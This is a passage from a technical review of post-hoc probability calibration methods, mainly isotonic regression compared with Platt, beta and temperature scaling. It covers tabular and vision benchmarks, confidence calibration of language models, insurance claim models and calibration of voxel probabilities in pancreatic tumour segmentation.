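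Ma and colleagues also found that harder data sets needed fewer calibration examples, which they attribute to the larger number of errors in the sample. At 82% accuracy, 50 examples include about nine wrong answers, compared with about 32 on GSMHard, where Llama was right 35% of the time. They suggest that deliberately including more wrong answers could reduce the number of labels needed. But this would select examples by label, so the fitted probabilities would need a correction like the one for undersampling.

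In a smaller experiment, *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares isotonic and sigmoid calibration of an AI judge's ratings with 50, 100, 200 and 295 training examples. Isotonic calibration had lower error with 100 and 200 examples and higher error with 50 and 295, but the difference never exceeded 0.005. With 50 examples, the isotonic error varied by 0.023 between repeats, compared with 0.014 for the sigmoid. The data are ratings, not probabilities, but the larger variation is what the trade-off predicts.

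*Beyond ECE* (2026) tested recalibration on boosted trees for 15 data sets, using the calibrated size ratio, a measure of risk from overconfident mistakes. Six of the 15 models were risky without recalibration, three after Platt scaling, and 11 after isotonic regression, several of them with extreme values. The paper attributes the increase under isotonic regression to top and bottom blocks with fitted values of exactly 1 or 0. Isotonic regression also had the best confidence-weighted accuracy of the three options, so anyone choosing by that metric alone would have picked it.

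### Remedies for small sets

Cross-fitting gets more calibration examples from the same labels. With 5,000 labelled cases, holding out a fifth leaves 1,000 for fitting the calibration map. Five-fold cross-fitting, which *Probability Calibration Trees* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2017) uses throughout, makes all 5,000 available, each scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. The five models score on slightly different scales, and the model people actually use, trained on all the cases, may be slightly more confident than any of them, so the map is a little off for that model.

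When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used three folds for boosted trees, Platt scaling had a lower log loss than isotonic regression on six of the eight problems, but the averages were almost equal, at 0.380 and 0.381. The average before recalibration was 0.484.

Another remedy is to soften the labels. Platt's original method replaces the label 1 with $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$, where $N_+$ is the number of positives in the calibration set, and adjusts the label 0 similarly. Aavola applied these softened labels before the isotonic fit. In the ten-point example, which has five positives, the top block would get 6/7, or 0.86, instead of 1. But the correction depends on the size of the whole set, not the block, so with 500 positives, a top block of three points that are positive by chance would still get 0.998.

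Binning before the fit sets a minimum block size. The analyst sorts the calibration examples by score, groups them in runs of, say, 50, and runs PAV on the group means, so every fitted value averages at least 50 labels. If the true rate at the top scores is 0.8, the chance that the highest fitted value is 1 falls from 80% to about 1 in 70,000. However, the map can't represent any change within a group, and with 200 examples it has at most four values.

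Leathart and colleagues describe a method from 2011 that draws a smooth increasing curve through representative points of the isotonic fit. Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve on log-odds, which had a lower root mean squared error than isotonic regression in all 24 of their simulated settings. The true curves in those simulations were also smooth, which favours their method. The method doesn't require the fitted curve to be non-decreasing, so it can reverse the order of two scores.

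The simplest remedy is a map with fewer parameters. Platt scaling on log-odds is a sensible default for a model that already outputs probabilities, because it can leave a calibrated model unchanged. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, add one parameter:

$$\log\frac{g(s)}{1-g(s)} = c + a\log s - b\log(1-s).$$

The beta calibration map is Platt scaling on log-odds when $a = b$, and it can bend low and high scores by different amounts when $a$ and $b$ differ. Kull and colleagues found it better than logistic calibration for naive Bayes and the boosting method AdaBoost. An analyst can choose between these maps and isotonic regression by comparing their cross-validated log loss on the calibration set.

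### Data that differ from the calibration set

A calibration set can correct for a mismatch between the training data and the deployment data if it resembles the deployment data. *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026) gives an example with 45.8 million online ad impressions over seven days. The model was trained on the first five days with only a tenth of the non-clicks, so its click probabilities were far too high. An isotonic fit to the 6.5 million scores from the sixth day reduced the ECE on the seventh from 0.41 to 0.0015. This is a favourable case, because consecutive days of the same traffic are unusually similar for real data.

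Correcting such a mismatch by formula, without new labels, is riskier. Phelps and colleagues also tried inverting their equation directly, which assumes that the scores are correct for the undersampled data. This was exact for a perfect model, but for a model that squeezed its scores toward 0.5, the error was 1.3 percentage points at an average rate of 2.08%, three times the error of isotonic regression with 100,000 cases. Brümmer and du Preez's likelihood-ratio correction is safer in this respect because they apply it after an isotonic fit, which has already removed the model's own errors.

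Fewer researchers have tested what happens when the calibration set differs from the test data. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) ran an early large study of this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using increasingly corrupted test data. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data worked well on clean and slightly corrupted data, but averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave much better probabilities as the corruption increased. They did not test isotonic regression.

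Ma and colleagues varied the source of the calibration set by fitting calibration maps on one data set or model and applying them unchanged to another. The table shows the change in expected calibration error (ECE) from isotonic regression and from temperature scaling. Negative numbers are improvements. "Easy" is GSM8K and "hard" is GSMHard, and the models are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

| Map fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | Isotonic | Temperature |
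|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy | Llama, hard | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, hard | Llama, easy | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, hard | Qwen, easy | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, easy | Qwen, easy | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, easy | Llama, easy | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, hard | Qwen, hard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
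| Qwen, hard | Llama, hard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |

The accuracies explain the first two rows. Llama's scores average close to 1 on both data sets. A map fitted on the easy set lowers them toward 0.82, which is still too high for the hard set but better than before. A map fitted on the hard set lowers them toward 0.35, which is much too low for the easy set. On harder data, almost any map that lowers an overconfident model's scores will therefore improve its calibration, so an improvement there is not evidence that the map transfers.

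The sixth row shows the worst failure. After the transfer from Qwen, Llama's ECE on the easy set is about 0.62, so the map must assign an average probability of only about 0.2 to answers that are right 82% of the time. Qwen's scores are almost all close to 1, so a slightly lower score, which is ordinary for Llama, probably indicates a less reliable answer from Qwen. The parametric map does no better, because Qwen needs a temperature of 3.9 and Llama only 1.8. Scores can keep their order after a change of model but no longer correspond to the same probability of being right, so Ma and colleagues advise matching the calibration data to both the model and the difficulty of the questions it will be used on.

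## Large benchmarks of post-hoc calibration methods

Small experiments can show how isotonic regression goes wrong, but measuring how often it does so in ordinary use takes a large benchmark. Berta and colleagues built *CalArena* to compare calibration methods on 1,791 pairs of a data set and a trained model, 1,750 of them on tabular data and 41 on images. The models range from logistic regression and boosted trees to vision transformers and neural networks pretrained on many tables. For each pair, the benchmark stores the model's predictions on a validation set and a test set. The researchers fit each calibration method to the validation predictions and score it on the test predictions, so every method corrects the same model.

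### Why a better Brier score means better calibration

The main measure in *CalArena* is how much recalibration lowers the Brier score. Since a calibration map can't reduce the refinement part of that score, any gain must come from better calibration. The decomposition also gives the exact amount by which merging scores increases the refinement part.

Suppose a map $g$ turns the score $f(X)$ into $g(f(X))$. Let $C$ be the true frequency of positives at the original score and $C_g$ the true frequency at the recalibrated value. If $g$ merges several scores, $C_g$ is the average of $C$ over the merged cases. The refinement part of the Brier score then changes by

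$$\mathbb{E}[C_g(1-C_g)] - \mathbb{E}[C(1-C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(C-C_g)^2\big],$$

which is never negative. The improvement in the Brier score is therefore

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{before}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{after}} = \big(\text{calibration}_{\text{before}} - \text{calibration}_{\text{after}}\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[(C-C_g)^2\big].$$

If the left-hand side is positive, the calibration part must have fallen by at least that much. When a map improves calibration by merging scores, the left-hand side also reflects any loss caused by the merging, which ECE ignores. This argument applies to expected scores, and a small gain on a single test set can be due to chance, which is one reason to average over many experiments.

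The gains look small because the Brier score squares the errors, so the tables below give them in hundredths. Removing a gap of 5 percentage points from every score would lower the Brier score by 0.0025, which the tables would show as 0.25.

### Isotonic regression on tabular data

The largest part of the benchmark, TabRepo-binary, has 832 experiments with eight common models on 104 two-class data sets. This table shows the average gains for some methods. The numbers in brackets are ranks among 20 entries, including the model without recalibration.

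| Method | ECE, 15 bins | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | 2.45 (1) | −0.44 (20) | −12.51 (18) |
| Isotonic regression | 1.81 (4) | 0.23 (12) | −16.22 (20) |
| Venn-Abers | 1.41 (7) | 0.28 (9) | 1.62 (4) |
| Centred isotonic regression | 1.10 (10) | 0.30 (5) | −16.19 (19) |
| Beta calibration | 0.97 (12) | 0.34 (4) | 1.22 (8) |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.92 (13) | 0.36 (1) | 1.27 (6) |
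| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.75 (16) | 0.30 (6) | 1.11 (9) |
| No recalibration | 0 (20) | 0 (18) | 0 (16) |

Isotonic regression ranks fourth on ECE, twelfth on the Brier score and last on log loss. The five best methods on ECE all group scores together, and they rank 20th, 15th, 16th, 12th and 19th on the Brier score. Grouping helps on ECE because each group's output is an average of labels, and because a few distinct outputs fill fewer of the 15 test bins, so less noise inflates the measurement. The Brier score also penalizes the information lost by grouping.

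Isotonic regression ranks last on log loss because it usually assigns fitted values of exactly 0 and 1 to its lowest and highest blocks. If the software keeps probabilities $10^{-15}$ away from 0 and 1, one wrong prediction of 0 or 1 in about 210 test cases is enough to produce the average rise of 0.16. At $10^{-7}$, it takes one in about 100. The 95% interval for the average change runs from a rise of 0.33 to a fall of 0.004, so the damage probably varies a great deal between data sets.

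The methods differ little in Brier score here. The best method beats isotonic regression by 0.0013, and the interval around every average gain includes zero. Berta and colleagues also calculate win rates, the share of competing methods that a method beats in an average experiment. The highest win rate on TabRepo-binary is about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the model without recalibration. For classical tabular models, then, no method reliably improves on the uncalibrated scores.

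### Centring, Venn-Abers prediction and logistic maps

Two other parts of the benchmark test two-class problems. TabArena-binary has 314 experiments with recent tabular models, and CV-binary has 13 experiments with image classifiers. The gains are again in hundredths.

| Method | TabArena, Brier | TabArena, log loss | Vision, Brier | Vision, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.15 | −2.91 | 3.02 | −23.39 |
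| Centred isotonic regression | 0.21 | −3.02 | 2.60 | −37.54 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.16 | 1.28 | 3.48 | 115.15 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.25 | 1.39 | 3.39 | 102.37 |
| Beta calibration | 0.25 | 1.43 | 3.17 | 111.55 |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.25 | 1.43 | 3.21 | 97.11 |

The image classifiers were badly overconfident, so nearly every calibration method helped, and the uncalibrated model had a win rate below 0.2. Plain isotonic regression, centred isotonic regression and histogram binning with equal-mass bins were the only methods that did not improve log loss. Plain isotonic regression made log loss worse even though it improved the Brier score by 0.030.

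Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps beat binned ones, and illustrate this with the gap between plain and centred isotonic regression. Centring raised the Brier gain on all three tabular sets where recalibration helped, but plain isotonic regression had the larger gain in the two-class vision experiments, 3.02 against 2.60. It was also slightly ahead on vision problems with more classes, 4.16 against 4.08. The two-class result comes from 13 experiments on three data sets, so it is weak evidence for either method, but it limits how far the conclusion about smoothness extends.

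One possible explanation is that centring does not preserve the averaging property. In the ten-point example, the three points with a fitted value of 1/3 average about 0.30 after centring. The average falls because the line between block centres is steeper on one side of the block than on the other. Neural network scores cluster near 0 and 1, which can make these slopes very unequal.

Centring doesn't fix the log loss either, since the map still outputs 0 and 1 at its ends. Venn-Abers prediction does fix it on all three two-class sets, because its merged probability never reaches 0 or 1. It improves the Brier score more than any other method on the vision set, but only slightly more than plain isotonic regression on tabular data.

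That advantage doesn't carry over to problems with many classes. On TabRepo-multiclass, which has 520 experiments, one-versus-rest Venn-Abers had a Brier gain of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for one-versus-rest isotonic regression. A likely reason is that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose there are ten classes and the top class has a calibrated probability of 0.95. If each of the other nine gets 1/52 instead of 0, which happens when about 50 negatives lie just above the new score, they add 0.17, and rescaling reduces the top class to 0.85.

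The logistic methods gave the most consistent results on two-class problems. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling on log-odds:

$$g(s) = \sigma(\gamma z^2 + \alpha z + \beta), \qquad z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The extra term is the right correction if the log-odds of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with different variances. With equal variances, $\gamma$ is zero and the map is ordinary Platt scaling.

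Berta and colleagues themselves developed quadratic scaling and the methods that came first and second on the multiclass sets, structured matrix scaling and structured vector scaling. They have published the predictions and code, so others can check the rankings. The case against plain isotonic regression on tabular data doesn't depend on their own methods, because beta calibration and Platt scaling on log-odds, which others developed, are nearly as good as quadratic scaling. Structured matrix scaling's first place depends more on their choices, such as running every method at fixed settings.

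### One thousand classes

The benchmark includes predictions from eight models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Isotonic regression improved top-class ECE but worsened every other metric. The accuracy column is in percentage points, and the other columns are in hundredths.

| Method | Top-class ECE | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3.84 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 2.57 |
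| Temperature scaling | 3.20 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 4.01 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 0.80 | −1.01 | −1.46 | −461.61 |
| Centred isotonic, one-versus-rest | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.99 | −354.46 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | 2.84 | −73.73 | −65.06 | −305.57 |

Even the gain in ECE is doubtful, because its interval runs from −1.1 to 2.7, whereas the intervals for the losses in accuracy and Brier score exclude zero.

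One-versus-rest calibration can change the predicted class or give the true class a probability of zero. Both risks are greater here because the whole ImageNet validation set contains only 50 images per class, so each of the 1,000 maps is fitted to very few positives. A zero for the true class can raise an image's Brier score considerably and its log loss far more. Top-class ECE does not penalize either error as long as confidence in the predicted class matches accuracy.

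Histogram binning is the extreme case. With ten bins that each hold the same number of images, the top bin for a class holds a tenth of all images, but only one image in 1,000 belongs to the class, so the fitted value in that bin can't exceed about 1%. A typical image lands in the top bin for about 100 classes, and after rescaling, each of them gets a probability near 1%. The model's predictions are then almost random and its confidence is very low. This makes it well calibrated but useless, yet its ECE is better than that of isotonic regression.

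Ensemble temperature scaling averages the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it keeps the predicted class, so accuracy doesn't change.

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling in 2017, and the results support them only in part. On the 20 multiclass vision experiments in *CalArena*, temperature scaling gains 8.57 on top-class ECE, still close to the best method's 8.87. On the Brier score it ranks seventh, with a gain of 4.09 against the best method's 5.17, because a single parameter can't correct each class separately. One-versus-rest isotonic regression gains slightly more on the Brier score, at 4.16, but is well behind on ECE. On ImageNet, which has too little data per class to fit separate corrections, the recommendation holds up on both measures.

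### When the calibration set comes out of the training data

*CalArena* starts with a finished model and a validation set, so it does not test whether an analyst with a fixed number of labels should hold some out of training for calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested this in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, using two-class tasks from TabArena. They trained 21 classifiers with five-fold cross-validation, set aside part of each training portion to fit five calibration methods, and compared the results with those of the same classifier trained on the full portion.

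Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score in 52.5% of cases and by 3.7% on average, which suggests that large gains for badly calibrated models outweigh many small losses. Beta calibration lowered the score in 57.5% of cases and Venn-Abers prediction in 54.2%, with average reductions of 3.9% and 4.1%, respectively.

The methods differed more clearly in log loss. Venn-Abers prediction lowered it by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of cases, so its average depends on large gains for some models.

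Recalibration often made strong models worse. TabICL (a neural network pretrained for tabular data), CatBoost (boosted trees) and the explainable boosting machine had a better average rank on log loss without recalibration than with it. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple older method, generally benefited.

The recalibrated models in this experiment also had less training data, so Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that they can't attribute the changes to either recalibration or the smaller training set. Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of a fixed model's scores, so it can't change the AUC. Yet the average AUC fell slightly with Platt scaling, which suggests that training on less data lowered it. All five methods lowered AUC more often than they raised it, although the average changes were below one percentage point.

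Less training data isn't the whole explanation, however. *CalArena* keeps the models fixed, and isotonic regression still raised the log loss by 0.029 on average. This helps separate the two causes, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both benchmarks use data from TabArena.

Accuracy hardly changed when the cut-off was kept at 0.5. The largest average gain for any method was 0.008%, so someone who only needs class labels would gain almost nothing from these methods. Venn-Abers prediction increased the computing time for new predictions by about 140%, whereas isotonic regression left it almost unchanged.

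Before recalibration, a classifier that predicts the overall frequency of positives for every case had the best average rank on ECI, a measure related to ECE. Manokhin and Grønhaug treat this as a known defect of such measures and rely mainly on log loss and the Brier score.

### A test on insurance claims

Neither benchmark can show whether a recalibrated model is calibrated, because the true frequencies are unknown. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, used a simulated portfolio of 500,000 Swiss motor insurance policies in which every policy's true claim rate is known. The outcome is a number of claims per year instead of a yes-or-no label, but calibration still means that the average rate among policies with the same predicted rate equals the prediction.

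The test has three steps:

1. Train a model on 60% of the policies. Then train a rival model, made of boosted trees, on those policies and another 20%.
2. For each value the original model predicts, check whether the rival's predictions for those policies are higher or lower on average.
3. On the last 20%, average the errors (claims minus prediction), with a plus sign where the rival was higher and a minus sign where it was lower. For a calibrated model, the average should be close to zero.

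This is nearly the same as the held-out estimate in *V-ECE*, which takes the sign from a map fitted on other cases. Gatti also ran the test with 80% of the policies for the original model and 10% for each of the other two parts.

All six models failed the test on both splits before recalibration. After isotonic recalibration, three of the 12 combinations of model and split passed at the 5% level, and no model passed on both splits. Gatti then kept the models fixed and simulated new claims 100 times. The table shows how often the test rejected each model.

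| Model | 60% split, before | 60% split, after | 80% split, before | 80% split, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 100 | 46 | 100 | 26 |
| Generalized additive model | 100 | 32 | 100 | 9 |
| Neural network | 100 | 65 | 98 | 60 |
| Neural network, overfitted | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Boosted trees | 100 | 96 | 80 | 54 |
| Boosted trees, overfitted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

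The true claim rates failed one to three times in 100, and a single average rate for everybody failed two to four times. Isotonic regression therefore helped the simpler models a good deal without making them fully calibrated.

Isotonic regression worsened the calibration of overfitted boosted trees on the 60% split, where the average test statistic rose from 11.4 to 15.4. Gatti fitted the isotonic map on the model's own training data, so the map learned from scores that were unrealistically good. The experiment doesn't test a map fitted on held-out data, the usual practice with flexible models. The failed tests also don't measure how large the remaining errors were, because a test on 50,000 or 100,000 policies can detect small ones.

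Gatti also tested a stricter property, that the prediction matches the true average for every combination of features, such as the driver's age and the car's power. All six recalibrated models failed that test in all 100 simulations on both splits. No function of the score could have fixed this, because policies with the same score can have different true rates.

### Confidence of language models

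Berta and colleagues leave language models to future work, partly because predicting the next word involves so many classes that few of the methods can handle it. Other researchers avoid this problem by turning the task into a two-class one, where a language model's answer is either correct or not and the score is some measure of the model's confidence.

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state a confidence with each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they fitted isotonic regression on a held-out validation set for five models. ECE fell from 61–89% to 1.5–6%.

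They also measured whether the confidence helps someone decide when to use an answer. In their setup, a correct answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ expresses how cautious the user is. The best rule is to answer when the probability of being correct is at least $t$. A user who follows the stated confidence $s$ answers whenever $t \le s$. Averaging over all $t$ between 0 and 1 gives

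$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The behavioral alignment score (BAS) is the average of $U$. A confident wrong answer lowers the score a lot, and always abstaining gives a score of zero.

The last column of this table, calculated for this report, is the expected BAS of a calibrated forecaster that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy $c$. This expected score is $c + (1-c)\ln(1-c)$. The accuracies come from the main experiment of Wu and colleagues.

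| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

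Recalibration removed nearly all the harm, but the results are about what a constant forecast would achieve. If Llama's confidence had separated its correct answers perfectly from its wrong ones, its BAS would have been about 0.19. The stated confidences evidently contained little information about which answers were correct, and no calibration map can add more. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different raw errors.

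Prompting also reduced the harm and required no labels. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each and took the most probable, its BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25.

Ma and colleagues compared isotonic regression with parametric maps on mathematical word problems, using five open models and three question sets, for 15 combinations. When the score was the average probability of the answer's tokens, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15. Much of that advantage seems to come from temperature scaling having only one parameter. With a second score, the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is right, they compared isotonic regression with two-parameter Platt scaling. Isotonic regression had the lower ECE in six combinations, Platt scaling had it in eight, and the two tied in one.

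For one model, Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of that second score from 0.055 to 0.076. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE for the stated confidence of three language models on seven data sets. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE in 19 of the 21 combinations, often from above 0.25 to below 0.05. In the other two, the ECE was already below 0.015, and in one of them it rose from 0.005 to 0.026.

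The choice of confidence score can matter as much as the calibration map. Ma and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over Llama-3.1-8B's whole response, including the reasoning, and got an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K without any calibration data. Isotonic regression on the answer tokens alone was slightly worse, at 0.056. On the harder GSMHard questions, the same average had an ECE of 0.457, while isotonic regression on the answer tokens had one of 0.064.

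## Isotonic calibration of voxel probabilities in medical segmentation

Most of the experiments so far treat their labelled cases as independent. Medical segmentation provides millions of labelled examples from a few dozen patients, and most of them are easy. A segmentation model gives each voxel (one cell of a three-dimensional scan, such as a CT volume) a probability of belonging to a structure such as a tumour. Software then usually makes a mask by keeping every voxel with a probability above 0.5.

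The mask discards information that doctors can use. If 1,000 voxels each have a 40% chance of being tumour, a mask with a cut-off of 0.5 contains none of them, although about 400 are tumour. Adding up the probabilities gives the right volume if they are calibrated. Popordanoska, Bertels and colleagues regard volume as the most important measurement doctors take from a segmentation (*On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation*, 2021). Tumour volume helps predict the response to radiotherapy, and the volume of a stroke lesion can affect the choice of treatment.

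Surgeons also need to know how far a tumour might extend. In pancreatic cancer, whether an operation is possible depends crucially on how much the tumour touches the neighbouring veins and arteries, according to *Segmentation-based Assessment of Tumor-Vessel Involvement for Surgical Resectability Prediction* (2023). A tumour probability of 0.3 along the wall of an artery shows the surgeon possible contact that a mask would leave out.

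### Calibration and volume

Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the calibration error limits the error in volume. Let $C$ be the true frequency of tumour at a voxel's score $f(X)$. The average of $C$ over all voxels equals the average of the labels $Y$, so

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)-Y]\,\big| = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)-C]\,\big| \le \mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-C| = \mathrm{ECE}.$$

The left-hand side is the volume error as a share of all voxels. The bound applies to a single scan if the ECE is computed on that scan alone. A small ECE can still allow a large volume error. In a region of one million voxels of 1 mm³ each, an ECE of 0.0147 allows an error of up to 14.7 ml, about the volume of a ball 3 cm across.

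An ECE calculated on voxels pooled from many scans doesn't limit the error for any one patient. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to 1,000 voxels in each of two scans, and all of them are tumour in one scan and none in the other. The model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled voxels, but it estimates a volume of 500 voxels for each patient when the true volumes are 1,000 and 0.

Popordanoska and colleagues examined 18 combinations of training loss and calibration method on 285 brain tumour scans and 94 stroke scans. In many scans, the ECE equalled the volume error, which happens when the model errs in the same direction at every score. All 18 models tended to underestimate large lesions and overestimate small ones. A single calibration map for all patients can't correct such errors, because the right correction for a given score differs between scans.

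### How TwinTrack uses isotonic regression

Pancreatic tumours often have blurred edges on CT, and experts disagree about where they end. Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026), in *TwinTrack*, treat this disagreement as information. They calibrate each voxel's score to the *mean human response*, the fraction of experts who mark the voxel as tumour:

$$\bar y(x) = \frac{y_1(x) + y_2(x) + \dots + y_N(x)}{N}.$$

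Here $N$ is the number of experts, and each expert's vote $y_i(x)$ is 1 for tumour and 0 for background. If two of five experts mark a voxel, its mean human response is 0.4. A calibrated output of 0.4 therefore estimates the share of experts who would mark the voxel as tumour. This share can differ from the chance that a pathologist would find cancer there if experts tend to overlook the same tissue.

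The method has three steps:

1. A low-resolution nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that configures itself for each data set, finds the pancreas. The software then widens the region so that it misses little.
2. Three high-resolution nnU-Nets, trained independently, score the voxels in this region, and the software averages their scores.
3. Isotonic regression maps the averaged tumour score to the mean human response.

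The networks learn from PANORAMA, a separate collection of CT scans. Only the third step needs scans marked by several experts, and Kirscher and colleagues fitted it on 40 scans that five experts had each marked.

Averaging should come before calibration, because an average of calibrated models may not be calibrated. Popordanoska and colleagues give an example with 100 positive and 200 negative cases. Two models both score the same 50 negatives 0 and the other 150 negatives 0.25. One model scores half the positives 1 and the other half 0.25, and the other model does the reverse. Each model is calibrated, because 50 of its 200 cases at 0.25 are positive. Their average scores every positive 0.625 and those 150 negatives 0.25, so its ECE is 0.25, although its scores still sum to the correct total of 100 positives.

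Kirscher and colleagues group the voxels from all 40 scans into 250 bins of equal size before the fit, as in the remedy for small calibration sets. They then run PAV on the mean human response in each bin, place each fitted value at its bin's mean score, and interpolate linearly between these points to get the rest of the map.

Most of the 250 bins contain only background. If 1% of the voxels in the region were tumour, they would fill 2.5 bins. A few fitted points would then determine the map over most of the range from 0 to 1, so it would be barely more flexible than Platt scaling.

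#### Why fitting to every expert is fitting to their mean

With five experts, an analyst could ask for the non-decreasing map $m$ that comes closest to all of them at once. Let $a_{b,i}$ be the fraction of voxels in bin $b$ that expert $i$ marks, $\bar y_b$ the average of these fractions over the $N$ experts, and $\hat c_b$ the bin's mean score. For each bin,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m(\hat c_b)-a_{b,i}\big)^2 = N\big(m(\hat c_b)-\bar y_b\big)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_{b,i}-\bar y_b\big)^2.$$

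The cross term disappears because the differences $a_{b,i}-\bar y_b$ sum to zero. The last term doesn't depend on $m$, so the map that best fits the experts' mean also best fits all the experts.

Suppose five experts mark 10%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the voxels in a bin, an average of 30%. If the map gives the bin a value of 0.5, the squared errors sum to 0.36. The formula splits this into $5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.20$, which would fall to zero if the map gave the bin 0.3, and 0.16 from disagreement among the experts, which is the same for every map.

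Models can instead be trained on the average of the experts' labels. Lemay, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty*, using scans of the spinal cord and of multiple sclerosis lesions. Conventional training with a Dice loss, which rewards overlap with the reference mask, gave overconfident models that understated the experts' disagreement, while training on averaged labels with a regression loss gave underconfident models that overstated it. A practical advantage of post-hoc calibration is that most of the training scans need only one expert.

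#### Results on 64 test scans

Kirscher and colleagues tested the method on 64 scans from a 2025 challenge on pancreatic tumours and nearby blood vessels. The Dice score measures the overlap of two masks $A$ and $B$ as $2|A \cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, so 1 is a perfect match. The challenge's thresholded Dice is the average Dice score after thresholding both the predicted probabilities and the mean human response at several levels. The volume error is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the sum of the predicted probabilities with a normal distribution fitted to the experts' volumes.

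| Calibration target | Thresholded Dice | ECE | Volume error (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.553 | 0.0156 | 6,032 |
| One expert | 0.300 | 0.0209 | 10,342 |
| Each expert separately, then averaged | 0.307 | 0.0209 | 9,860 |
| Mean human response (TwinTrack) | 0.569 | 0.0147 | 5,924 |

TwinTrack raised the thresholded Dice by 0.016 and lowered the ECE by 6% compared with no recalibration. Both differences were significant when Kirscher and colleagues compared the methods on the same resampled scans, but the improvement in volume error was not. TwinTrack also estimated tumour contact with lower error than the uncalibrated model for all five vessels, though the difference was significant only for the celiac artery.

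The method won the challenge, but this is weak evidence that the calibration step helped. The challenge ranked whole pipelines, and the uncalibrated networks were already within 0.016 Dice of the final result.

### The same voxel order with half the Dice

All four rows of the table come from the same networks. Isotonic maps and averages of them never reverse the order of two scores, so the voxel rankings are identical apart from ties. Yet the thresholded Dice ranges from 0.300 to 0.569.

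A mask made by thresholding voxel probabilities at a fixed cut-off depends on their values as well as their order, so an order-preserving map can raise or lower the Dice score. Suppose a model scores 1,000 voxels 0.9 and another 1,000 voxels 0.6, and the mean human response is 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. At a cut-off of 0.5, the reference mask contains only the first group but the model's mask contains both, so the Dice score is 0.67. Mapping the model's scores to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the Dice score to 1, while mapping them to 0.45 and 0.1 leaves the model's mask empty and lowers the Dice score to 0.

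This explains how the Dice could fall, but not why it fell for these particular maps. By the equations above, the average of the five experts' maps should be close to the map fitted to their mean. If each expert's marking rate rises from bin to bin, PAV leaves the rates unchanged, so each expert's map returns $a_{b,i}$ and the average of the five maps is exactly $\bar y_b$. Interpolation preserves this equality because all the maps use the same 250 scores as corner points.

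Fitting one map to the experts' average rates and averaging maps fitted to each expert can give different results only where some expert's rates are out of order. Suppose that in two neighbouring bins one expert has rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and another has rates of 0.4 and 0.3. The average rates, 0.30 and 0.35, are already in order, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged. Fitted separately, the second expert's rates merge to 0.35 in both bins, and the average of the two maps is 0.275 and 0.375, a difference of only 0.025 in each bin.

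Three properties of PAV limit the difference in general:

- Merging never changes the overall mean. The averaged map and the map to the mean therefore predict the same total tumour volume across the calibration bins.
- The averaged map reaches at least as high. In the top bin, PAV returns the largest mean rate of any run of bins that ends there, and the average of five maxima is never below the maximum of the average. A ceiling too low for the upper cut-offs can't explain the lost Dice unless TwinTrack's own map has it too.
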